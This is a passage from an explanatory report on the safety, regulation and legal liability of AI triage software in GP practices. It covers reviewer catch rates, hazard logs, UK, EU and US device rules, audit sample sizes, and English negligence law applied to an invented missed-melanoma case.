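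Penda's red pop-ups, which clinicians had to acknowledge, are the best available test of forced prompts. The company measured the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, including visits with clinicians who didn't have the tool, for whom the software ran silently in the background. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts had made almost no difference to what clinicians did.

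Part of the problem was that the software responded slowly, so some alerts arrived too late. Penda had also found in testing that clinicians disliked changing a plan they had already explained to the patient. It sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were clear only after these changes.

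Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the later randomised trial, which added no incentives or enforcement. They rated about 92% of the AI's recommendations safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. A compulsory click is therefore weak protection without fast software, alerts that are usually right and someone who follows up when staff ignore them. Forcing clinicians to follow the advice would be worse, because some of it was unsafe.

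### Safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer's judgement

However it is designed, human review will miss some urgent patients who were labelled routine. Other safeguards can limit the harm to them, and most are inexpensive.

**Safety-netting** gives the patient clear instructions for seeking help again. For the man on the stairs, the message could be: "If the tightness comes on while you are resting, or doesn't go away when you stop, call 999. If we haven't phoned you by Thursday evening, ring the practice." Safety-netting works even when everyone has misjudged the case, because the patient will notice changes that weren't on the form. It works less well for diseases that cause no warning symptoms, and for patients who don't understand the message or don't want to bother anyone.

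Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that safety-netting text should be consistent with the reasons for the triage rating. That avoids confusing the patient, but if the reasons are wrong, the advice may be wrong in the same way. A tool that wrongly attributes angina to poor fitness might advise a patient to come back if he is no fitter in six weeks. The text should therefore also cover the most dangerous plausible explanation, even if the software rates it as very unlikely. Doctors who oversaw AMIE often made this kind of correction by adding advice about when to seek more urgent care.

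**A route that needs no app** protects people whom the software serves badly or doesn't reach. Patients in the Boston study needed a computer, an account on the clinic's website and English as their primary language. They tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, over half of whom were over 60. A practice that relied on such a tool alone would miss many of the people most likely to be seriously ill. Patients also need to know that they can still phone or go to the front desk, since some who spoke to HSSIB believed that the online form had replaced both. These routes must give the same access to urgent appointments. If the receptionist only fills in the same form for a worried caller, the caller still depends on the software, and information may be lost when the receptionist enters it.

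**A named owner at each handover** is responsible for a request, test result or referral until someone else accepts it. Sending it doesn't end that responsibility, because the recipient may not read it. In Martin Ormond's case, a named owner would have had to open the urgent report on his heart tracing, act on it and record having done so. In the case of the accidentally cancelled urology referral, an owner at the practice would have noticed within weeks that no appointment had arrived.

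Each handover needs an owner, a deadline and someone to cover when the owner is away. If the owner is a named doctor who works two days a week, an urgent result can go unread until the following Monday. Practices can instead assign the task to whoever holds a particular role that day, as long as everyone can see who that is. The software can list handovers that nobody has accepted by the deadline, which is simpler than judging chest pain and something it can do more reliably.

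Reviewers need **enough time** for any of the review designs to work as intended. The deferral formula shows when a longer review is worthwhile. Suppose that doubling a review from two minutes to four raises the catch rate from 20% to 50%. R doubles, but the benefit rises two and a half times, so the longer review is the better use of a clinician's time. If the catch rate rose only to 30%, it would be better to review more cases at two minutes each. Choosing well between the two requires measuring the catch rate, for instance by adding a few invented requests with known answers to the queue.

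If the English triage doctor spent four minutes on each of the day's 300 requests, the work would take 20 hours. The practice would need at least two doctors on triage, or rules that send fewer requests to them. Without either, it would still have a human reviewer on paper, but that person could not realistically do the checking.

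## Approval, safety standards and monitoring across organisations

A practice that buys triage software relies on the manufacturer to have tested it and worked out how it could harm patients. The manufacturer relies on the practice to use it as intended and to give reviewers enough time. Both have legal duties, which depend on the country and on whether the software counts as a medical device.

### When triage software is a medical device in Britain

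In Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Software that interprets symptoms and recommends how urgently the patient needs care generally meets that definition, whether it uses fixed rules or a language model, but an online form that only passes on the patient's words doesn't.

AI devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and manufacturers need evidence that the devices work for their specified use, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report*. The MHRA, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, is Britain's device regulator. The specified use matters for triage because evidence that a tool can sort an inbox for staff doesn't show that it can safely send patients to a pharmacist by itself.

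Devices fall into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. An independent body has to assess products in Class IIa and above before they go on sale. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. Britain's classes come from European rules of the early 1990s, which were mostly about physical equipment, and triage software has often ended up in Class I. The government set out its approach to reforming the regulations in June 2022, and the reform was still under way when DHSC's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* came out.

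HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, so regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The National Commission, an independent body that advises the MHRA, thinks some may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them. Britain also accepts devices certified under EU rules, so two neighbouring practices may use similar tools that have been through very different checks.

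According to HTN, the MHRA has confirmed that device law does not cover software further along the chain that is intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The software that wrongly writes "no family history of heart disease" in the referral letter for the man on the stairs may therefore not be a device, although the heart clinic will rely on that letter. The exclusion depends on the GP checking the draft.

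### Hazard logs and safety cases

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT in general, so they apply to triage software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must have a process for managing clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, a named clinician trained in risk management who takes responsibility for the safety work. Organisations using the product need their own officer and a similar process.

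The main working document is the hazard log, a list of the ways the software could contribute to harm. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets out what suppliers have to submit, requires the log to follow each hazard from its discovery through to the monitoring of whatever the supplier did about it. The supplier also submits a risk management plan and a safety case, the written argument that the product is safe enough to use. An entry in the log might look like this:

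| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software rates a patient with angina as routine |
| Possible cause | The patient writes "tight", but the rule looks for "pain" |
| Possible harm | A heart attack during a two-week wait |
| What the manufacturer does | Adds "tight", "pressure" and "heavy" to the rule |
| What the practice does | Has a clinician read every routine request the same day |
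| How they will know it works | Regular audits of requests rated routine |

The manufacturer may rely on the clinician's check when it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the practice then switches on direct booking, it removes the check, but the manufacturer's safety case still includes it. Even if the practice keeps the check, a catch rate of 25%, as in the eardrum experiment, would leave 15 of every 20 missed patients in the routine queue. The practice is best placed to find these problems, in its own assessment under DCB0160, because only it knows who reads the requests and how long they have.

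A small practice is unlikely to have a doctor trained to act as a safety officer, so it may have to borrow one from its regional health board. If it adopts the supplier's documents instead, nobody will have checked whether the supplier's assumptions are true at that practice.

A provider's duties continue after launch. The NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service tells providers to assess the effect of any update or new feature and to work with the developer to make sure the change is safe. Providers also need to watch older products that the developer no longer supports, since these are more likely to get worse.

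#### Legal force and revision

Sources differ on the legal force of the standards. The AI and Digital Regulations Service says that DCB0160 legally requires this monitoring in England and Wales. But according to NHS England, health and care bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions of both standards, which date from 2018. This means, roughly, that they must take the standards seriously and need a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since strengthened the law to allow mandatory standards, which have been able to bind organisations since July 2025 and IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

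In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They found gaps in how the standards deal with AI, interacting systems and cooperation between organisations, which are the main difficulties in a chain from patient to specialist. They also thought that too little happened to organisations that didn't comply.

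NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It will next summarise the responses and propose how to revise the standards. Until new versions are in force, the NHS is expanding AI triage under standards from 2018, when few people were considering language models for GP practices.

### The European Union

Triage software usually needs an outside check before sale in the EU. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least. The software goes into Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and into Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A triage tool can end up in a lower class than the rule's wording implies, because EU guidance also considers how directly the software determines what happens to the patient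 and how serious the patient's situation is. Read literally, the rule would put nearly every triage tool in Class III, since any of them could miss a heart attack. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device rules, including the classification of software.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for AI it classes as high-risk. Triage software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment (Class IIa and above), or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A tool that sorts ordinary requests to a family doctor isn't obviously an emergency triage system, even though a few of those requests turn out to be emergencies. However, most such tools will be high-risk as medical devices anyway.

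The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

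These are sensible requirements, but awareness is a weak safeguard. The nurses and doctors in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The Act sets no minimum catch rate or minimum time per case. A practice could train its triage doctor well, give them full authority to overrule the software, and still allow only two minutes per request.

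High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the manufacturer and the user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if other law requires it. Six months could be too short for a referral. The English patient whose melanoma went unrecognised for more than six months would have reached the specialist after the minimum period had ended.

### The United States

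American law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it reissued in January 2026. To qualify, the software must work with ordinary medical information and not analyse scans or signals from the body. It must make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons for them independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

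The 2026 version is more relaxed than the 2022 one. The FDA previously thought that software had to offer a list of options to qualify. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgency remains a problem, because a clinician who has to act immediately may not have time to review the software's reasoning. The same argument could apply to a doctor with 300 requests to read, although that doctor is short of time because of the practice's staffing, not the patient's condition.

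Software that advises patients can't qualify, because a patient isn't a health professional. A symptom checker for the public can therefore be a medical device. But under a separate policy on mobile apps, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain low-risk products. Its examples include software that comes very close to triage, taking a user through a questionnaire about symptoms and recommending what type of healthcare facility to go to. Patients, who are the least able to check the advice, may therefore be using a product that the FDA has never examined.

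### What Britain plans to change

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Alastair Denniston, an eye consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was deputy chair. Its final report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September and made 44 recommendations. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Manufacturers' duties won't change until the government and the MHRA turn the recommendations into rules and guidance.

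**Staged authorisation** would let new AI models into the NHS early, under close supervision, and give them fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in real use. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. According to HTN, the first users would be providers that could show they were ready for AI.

Early access would suit triage software because what it most lacks is evidence of what happens to real patients. But a practice that qualifies as ready for AI probably has more time and better-trained reviewers than most, so it may catch errors that an ordinary practice would miss. Manufacturers should therefore have to show results from ordinary practices too before full authorisation. When the commissioners discussed early access in March, members insisted that manufacturers must still be able to demonstrate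 safety, performance and better outcomes for patients, according to the MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026).

**Continuous monitoring** would follow a device throughout its working life instead of relying on one approval. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and follow a set process for reporting any decline. Haris Shuaib, who runs Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in the NHS, told the MHRA that performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company would benefit from such a rule, but the point is plausible because patients, staff and software all change. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to do the monitoring.

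Public safety information would let anyone look up the incidents reported for a particular AI device. This would help patients and practices, as long as they could also see how many people use each product. A tool might have the most reports only because it has the most users, or because its users are the most conscientious about reporting.

Manufacturers that break the law and put patients at risk could be fined under proposals described in *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* (Coates, 2026). Providers and the public would also get earlier warnings of possible safety problems. Fines may encourage manufacturers to investigate errors they know about, but could also discourage them from looking for new ones unless the law requires them to look.

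Two less prominent recommendations could matter just as much for triage. One is that contracts between manufacturers and providers should state which risk controls each has promised, which would help prevent safety cases from relying on checks the practice doesn't do. The other is that the MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually use a product. HSSIB particularly welcomed this second recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). A manufacturer that followed such guidance might test its software together with a tired reviewer, as well as against labelled cases.

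The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The agency will begin consulting in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and in which class, so triage tools now in Class I may stay there for some time. It has also opened the third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators test new approaches. This phase covers the monitoring of devices already in use.

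### Why nobody sees the whole case

Suppose the software rates the man on the stairs as routine, and nine days later he has a heart attack. The hospital records the heart attack but probably not the online form. His practice gets a letter from the hospital, but whoever files it may have no reason to look up his earlier online request. The manufacturer has a log of his answers and the rating, but no record of the heart attack. All three could review their own records carefully and find no error by the software.

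Alamoudi and colleagues found that few studies of AI triage keep checking the software's predictions after launch, track its performance for different groups or report incidents systematically. They recommend logs, version control, safety dashboards and periodic retesting. A manufacturer's dashboard can show how many patients the software rated as routine, but not how many of them were ill, unless someone sends the manufacturer that information.

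Reporting an incident could connect the records, but only if someone recognises the incident first. In England, staff can report harm through the NHS's national service for learning from patient safety events. Staff and patients can report a suspected device fault to the manufacturer, or to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, which the Commission wants to improve. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents involving their devices in Great Britain to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner for the most serious. The deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the incident, which in the man's case might never happen.

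Individual reports are also better for finding faults than for measuring error rates. If an update stops the software recognising the word "chest", a few reports may be enough to reveal the fault. But software with 90% sensitivity misses one urgent patient in ten even when it works as its manufacturer described, so the manufacturer could reasonably conclude from one missed angina case that nothing was wrong with the product. Finding out whether the software misses one urgent patient in ten or one in four requires counting both the urgent patients and the misses.

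### What to record, and how a finding could travel back

To trace one case afterwards, an investigator would need at least the following records:

| Who holds it | What to keep | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The patient's exact words and answers, the software version and settings, the rating and the time | Whether the software had the key fact and what it did with it |
| Practice | What the reviewer saw, any change they made, when someone contacted the patient and what advice they gave | Whether anyone had a real chance to catch the error |
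| Specialist service | The referral as it arrived, the priority, the date of the first appointment and the final diagnosis | Whether the case was urgent and how long the patient waited |

All three also need a shared case number. Without one, the investigator has to match records by name and date, which is slow and needs access to a lot of personal information.

With rule-based software, an investigator can reproduce a rating by entering the same answers into the same version. A language model may give a different rating the second time, and the model's developer may have withdrawn that version. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the original output as well as the input. It should also record when a practice changes a setting, because a missed case may result from someone raising a cut-off to reduce false alarms.

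A specialist's finding could then reach the manufacturer with little extra work for the specialist. The case number would travel with the referral. The heart clinic would send back its diagnosis and tick a box to show whether the patient should have come sooner. The practice's system would pair that answer with the original request, and someone at the practice would check whether the software, the reviewer or the wait was to blame. The manufacturer would get the case number, the finding and the practice's conclusion, but not the patient's name. If it found a fault, it would update its hazard log and warn every other practice that used the product.

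The hardest part would be deciding what was urgent at the time. The specialist knows the outcome, so tightness on the stairs can easily seem an obvious warning in hindsight. The man may also have got worse after he filled in the form. A fairer method is to show the original request to a clinician who doesn't know the outcome, alongside others that turned out to be harmless. The route would also miss anyone the practice never referred.

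Hospital records can help find some of those patients. Each month, the health service could list every patient whom the software rated routine and who had an emergency admission within a week. Suppose that in the worked example of 10,000 requests, this list included 50 of the 8,350 patients rated routine, and 8 of those 50 were among the 20 missed patients. Reviewing the 50 cases could find all 8. A random sample of 50 of the 8,350 would have about a one in nine chance of including any missed patients.

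A list like this gives only a minimum, because it leaves out people who died at home and people with slow diseases such as cancer, for whom a week is far too short. Some of the admissions would also be unrelated to the original request. To estimate how many urgent patients the software misses in total, someone still has to audit a random sample of routine cases.

### How many routine cases to audit

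Random audits of a rare error need to be large. In the worked example, 20 of the 8,350 cases rated routine were urgent, a rate of 0.24%. Suppose a manufacturer says its software does better than that, and auditors check a random sample of routine cases and find no misses. If the true rate of misses is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is:

chance of no misses = (1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a rate of 0.24% with 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less. That gives:

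n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0024) ≈ 1,250

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the rate. Smaller audits rule out much less:

| Routine cases audited without finding a miss | Highest rate still plausible | Missed patients among 8,350 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 246 |
| 420 (about a 5% sample) | 0.71% | 59 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 5 |

A practice could check 100 routine cases and find nothing wrong even if the software was missing 12 times as many patients as in the worked example.

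These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every urgent case. An auditor who recognises only half would need to check about 2,500 cases to rule out the same rate. Reviewing each case for longer would help, but at ten minutes each, 1,250 cases would take 208 hours.

Requiring no misses at all is also strict. If the auditors find one miss, they need nearly 2,000 cases in total to rule out a miss rate of 0.24%. Software that misses half as many patients as the software in the worked example would get through an audit of 1,250 cases without a miss only about 22% of the time. A regulator that failed software for any miss would therefore reject a lot of fairly good software. It should plan for a larger audit and decide in advance how many misses are acceptable.

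Checking 1,400 cases is a lot of work for one practice, but 200 practices that use the same product could check seven each, which would take each practice just over an hour. The manufacturer is the obvious organisation to coordinate the audit because it knows which practices use which version. But it shouldn't choose or judge the cases, because it has an interest in finding no misses.

Pooling can hide a problem that affects only some patients. If a group sends 2% of all requests, a random sample of 1,250 will include about 25 from that group. If auditors find no misses among those 25, they can rule out only miss rates above 11%. To check whether the software is safe for people who don't speak English well, for example, auditors have to deliberately include more of these patients' requests.

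Updates are a further difficulty, because an audit applies only to the version it tested. Auditors would need nearly 10,000 routine cases from before an update, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the update had doubled the rate of misses from 0.24% to 0.48%. A manufacturer that updates its software every month can't collect that many cases each time. But before releasing a new version, it can run that version on old requests with known outcomes and have clinicians look at every case where the urgency would be lower than before. That would catch a rule that had stopped recognising "tight", if someone had kept the man's original words.

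## Who is legally liable when a case is missed

The records that help an investigator trace an error can also help a patient win compensation. But a patient who sues usually has to show that a particular person or organisation owed her a duty of care, was careless, and harmed her as a result. That is hard when five parties handled her case and most of them relied on the one before.

### An invented case: the changing mole

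In March, a 46-year-old woman writes on her practice's online form that a mole on her calf "has got bigger since Christmas and gone two colours", and attaches a blurred photo. The software rates the request as routine and gives the practice a summary: "Mole on calf, no bleeding, would like it checked." Her GP reads the summary, glances at the photo, accepts the rating and sends a non-urgent referral that repeats the summary. At the hospital, the dermatologist who sorts referrals leaves the referral in the routine queue. In October, a specialist examines the mole. It is a melanoma, and it has spread to a lymph node.

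NICE's guidance for GPs on suspected cancer includes a points system for moles. Growth scores two points and irregular colour another two, and a GP should urgently refer any mole that scores three or more. The patient's mole scored four by her own description, but would have scored none by the summary that both doctors read.

She could make a case against each of the five parties, and each would have an answer:

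| Party | What she would say it did wrong | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Sold software that dropped the growth and colour change from the summary and underrated the mole | It tested the software properly and warned practices about its limits |
| Practice | Adopted the tool without checking it, or gave the GP too little time to review its ratings | It chose carefully, and the GP could open the original form |
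| GP | Accepted "routine" without reading her words | Responsible GPs rely on such summaries |
| Specialist | Left the referral as routine without asking for a better photo | The letter gave no hint of danger |
| Hospital | Let routine referrals with unusable photos wait for months, and is answerable for its specialist | Its system was reasonable and its specialist wasn't careless |

### The Taskforce's statement on English law

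Very few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts. The best available guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement of July 2026 by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It sets out how existing law would probably apply. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes the use of English law for new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the Taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

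The Statement doesn't bind any court, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements, on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker belonged to the expert group behind the new Statement, so isn't a neutral judge of its importance, though other law firms also expect it to be influential.

The Taskforce concludes that ordinary negligence law can deal with AI. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which may exclude a triage tool that only follows fixed rules. But the woman with the mole would have to prove the same things whether or not the tool counts as AI.

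AI has no legal personality, so it can't own anything, owe anyone a duty or be a defendant. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's carelessness, but a practice can't be vicariously liable for its software, because software can't commit a legal wrong. The practice can still be vicariously liable for a receptionist or doctor who uses the software carelessly.

### When a doctor's reliance on AI is careless

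English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to decide whether a doctor was negligent. A doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would have acted in the same way, even if other doctors would have disagreed. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion has to withstand logical analysis, so a judge can reject a common practice that makes no sense.

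Bolam is likely to remain central when AI is involved, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The GP's lawyers would look for experts to testify that responsible GPs rely on summaries when they sort routine requests. The patient's lawyers would reply that the GP could have opened her original text with one click, and that it is illogical to judge a mole without reading what the patient said about it. The patient probably has the better argument. If the software had hidden her text, the GP's position would be much stronger and the practice's weaker.

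The experiments on automation bias suggest that many GPs would have accepted the rating too. That doesn't amount to a defence, because the experiments measure how often people accept bad advice, while the Bolam test is whether responsible doctors would defend accepting it.

The Taskforce also expects professionals to understand the tools they use. A GP who didn't know that the summary could leave out the patient's main worry would struggle to show they had taken reasonable care. Clyde & Co, a firm that advises insurers, recommends that clinicians who consult chatbots record why they used the tool, what they typed, and why they agreed with the output. That is sensible for an occasional difficult diagnosis but hard to imagine doing for each of 300 requests in a day.

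The court would compare the dermatologist with other dermatologists who sort referrals by letter. Nothing in this letter suggested cancer, so the claim would depend on whether a responsible dermatologist would have asked for a sharper photo. If the GP had copied the patient's words into the letter, the dermatologist would find it very hard to defend leaving the referral as routine. The GP's poor letter therefore weakens the patient's claim against the dermatologist.

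#### Liability for not using AI

A doctor could also be negligent for failing to use AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and could have been bought at a reasonable price. Bolam applies here too, so the patient would have to show that no responsible body of radiologists would have gone without the system, or that their reasons for doing so were illogical.

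A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that this suggestion met some scepticism, and infers that liability is likely only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome. The woman with the mole would struggle to argue that the hospital should have used skin-cancer software such as DERM. NICE has recommended DERM only for a limited period while it gathers evidence, so a dermatologist has a logical reason to wait for that evidence. If the evidence is good, the argument that hospitals should use such software will get stronger each year.

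### Duties that the practice and the hospital can't pass on

The practice is liable for the negligence of a GP it employs. It can also be negligent in its own right, for example if nobody checked whether the tool was suitable for skin problems.

A health provider can be liable for misleading information even when it comes from someone without clinical training. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist at an emergency department told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse should have seen him within half an hour. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled that the hospital trust had breached its duty by giving him misleading information. A practice that uses a triage tool to tell a patient her mole can wait is giving her much the same kind of information.

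Some duties, including a hospital's duty to its patients, are also non-delegable, meaning that an organisation can pay someone else to do the work but stays responsible for the care with which they do it. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust uses another company's diagnostic AI and a defect in it harms a patient. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, although it can try to recover the money from them. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The Taskforce added its discussion of non-delegable duties after consulting on a draft that covered only vicarious liability.

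A GP practice probably owes a similar duty. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed one to NHS patients treated by self-employed dentists. Applying that ruling to GPs would require only a small extension, but applying it to software instead of a self-employed dentist would require a larger one.

It is less clear what happens if nobody was careless. Traditionally, a hospital with a non-delegable duty has had to pay when somebody, such as a contractor, was careless. Suppose the manufacturer tested its software well, the practice chose it well and the GP relied on it reasonably, but it still missed the melanoma. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) interprets the Statement to mean that the organisation that owes the duty is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent. A defendant would argue that this turns a duty to take care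 into a guarantee that the software is right. No English court appears to have settled the point for AI triage, and it will determine whether some patients get any compensation.

### What the manufacturer owes the patient

The manufacturer has a contract with the practice or the health service, but not with the patient. She would have to show that it owed her a duty anyway. In the Taskforce's view, the developer of a specialised tool may owe one if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that the professionals using the tool would find them hard to detect, and that the errors would cause harm.

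The Taskforce had radiology software in mind, but its reasoning applies at least as well to triage software. When a summary leaves out the key symptom, the GP reading it will find the omission hard to detect. The manufacturer would point out that the GP could open the original form. That argument is much weaker if few GPs do so and the manufacturer's own usage data show this.

The developer of a general-purpose language model faces less legal risk. The Taskforce thinks the developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it couldn't have foreseen or that others hadn't tested enough, even if the triage tool runs on its model. A&O Shearman calls the companies that build products on such models the "squeezed middle", because they may have to accept liability to their customers without being able to pass it on to the model's developer.

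The patient would then have to prove carelessness. One missed melanoma proves little, because even software that works as described misses some. She would have a better case if the manufacturer had never tested the summaries on skin problems, or had received complaints about missing symptoms and done nothing. Her claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the fault difficult to predict, according to Mandagere (2026) in *You could be liable for not using AI*.

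The Taskforce also suggests that a developer who has sent out updates to reduce risks may be more likely to owe a duty. That seems to reward companies for leaving faults alone. A&O Shearman replies that a company that fails to fix a known fault risks breaching its duty and makes an injury more likely.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Whittaker's summary, however, places this statement under causation, which concerns whether the AI's own unpredictable behaviour relieves its developer of blame. The Taskforce compares AI to a child, whose limited independence doesn't usually excuse the adult responsible. If the statement concerns only causation, the patient still has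 to prove a duty and a breach.

### Did the carelessness cause the harm?

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. The test works well in the mole case, even though several parties made mistakes, because each error was a "but for" cause of the delay. If the software had rated the mole as urgent, this GP would have accepted that rating too and referred the patient urgently. If the GP had read her words, or the dermatologist had asked for a better photo, she would also have been seen within weeks.

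If more than one party was careless, each careless party is liable to the patient for the whole loss, and they then divide it among themselves under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Suppose the court awards £300,000 and holds the manufacturer 50% responsible, the practice 30% and the hospital 20%. The patient can collect the full amount from the hospital, which then has to recover £240,000 from the other two. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the patient loses nothing, but the practice and the hospital have to absorb its £150,000 share.

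The manufacturer might argue that the GP's carelessness was the real cause. Courts seldom clear an earlier party completely just because a later one was also careless. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), the Court of Appeal held a GP practice liable for delaying a baby's referral, even though the hospital then treated the baby negligently. If the manufacturer's safety case relies on a GP's check, the manufacturer would also struggle to argue that a poor check was unforeseeable.

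The manufacturer has a stronger argument if the GP testifies that they ignored the rating and made up their own mind, because that would mean the rating made no difference. The software's summary could still have misled the GP.

Mishcon de Reya explains a more flexible approach, material contribution to damage, for cases where "but for" causation doesn't work. It can apply when several parties' breaches contributed to a single harm but none was enough on its own. Suppose the practice had left the form unread for a month and the hospital had then taken another six. If experts agree that the seven months allowed the cancer to spread, but can't say which delay was decisive, the patient might succeed against both. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach couldn't apply to AI. Lawyers disagree about the limits of the rule, so defendants would contest it.

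The *Fairchild* rule comes from a case about workers whose employers had all exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show scientifically which exposure had caused the cancer, so the court accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce says a similar approach might be possible where the opacity of AI makes ordinary proof impossible. It would probably be of little use here, because the disputed facts are mostly about people and tumours, which doctors know a fair amount about.

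#### Whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped

The patient also has to show what an earlier diagnosis would have changed. If the melanoma hadn't yet spread in March, the delay caused the lymph node surgery and the drug treatment that followed. If it had already spread, the delay may have changed little.

Claims about survival are even harder to win. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The mistake delayed his treatment by about nine months and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. England's highest court rejected his claim for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even with a prompt referral.

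The court treats any probability above 50% as certain and any below it as zero. A patient whose chance of survival falls from 60% to 40% can therefore claim for lost life expectancy, but one whose chance falls from 45% to 5% can't, although her chance fell by twice as much. The second patient could still claim for any pain and treatment that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her.

### Missing evidence

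Suppose the manufacturer kept the rating but not the summary that the GP saw. The Taskforce thinks a court could then judge the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically, if the defendant should have kept the missing record. This principle comes from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, in which a shipping company hadn't measured the noise that a deafened crew member complained of. Mandagere reports that the principle might apply to a developer who should have recorded certain inputs, or to a professional who should have written down a decision about whether an output was reliable.

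Experts could also rerun the software with the original words and photo, then with a sharper photo or different wording, to find out what affected the result. With a language model, they might have to run the same request hundreds of times and report how often the model classified it as routine.

The patient's own conduct could reduce her damages. The practice could argue contributory negligence if she watched the mole double in size over the summer without calling, despite being clearly told to call back within two weeks if it changed further. This defence is only ever partial, and the Taskforce thinks it more likely to succeed against commercial users of AI than against private individuals.

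### Who pays in the NHS

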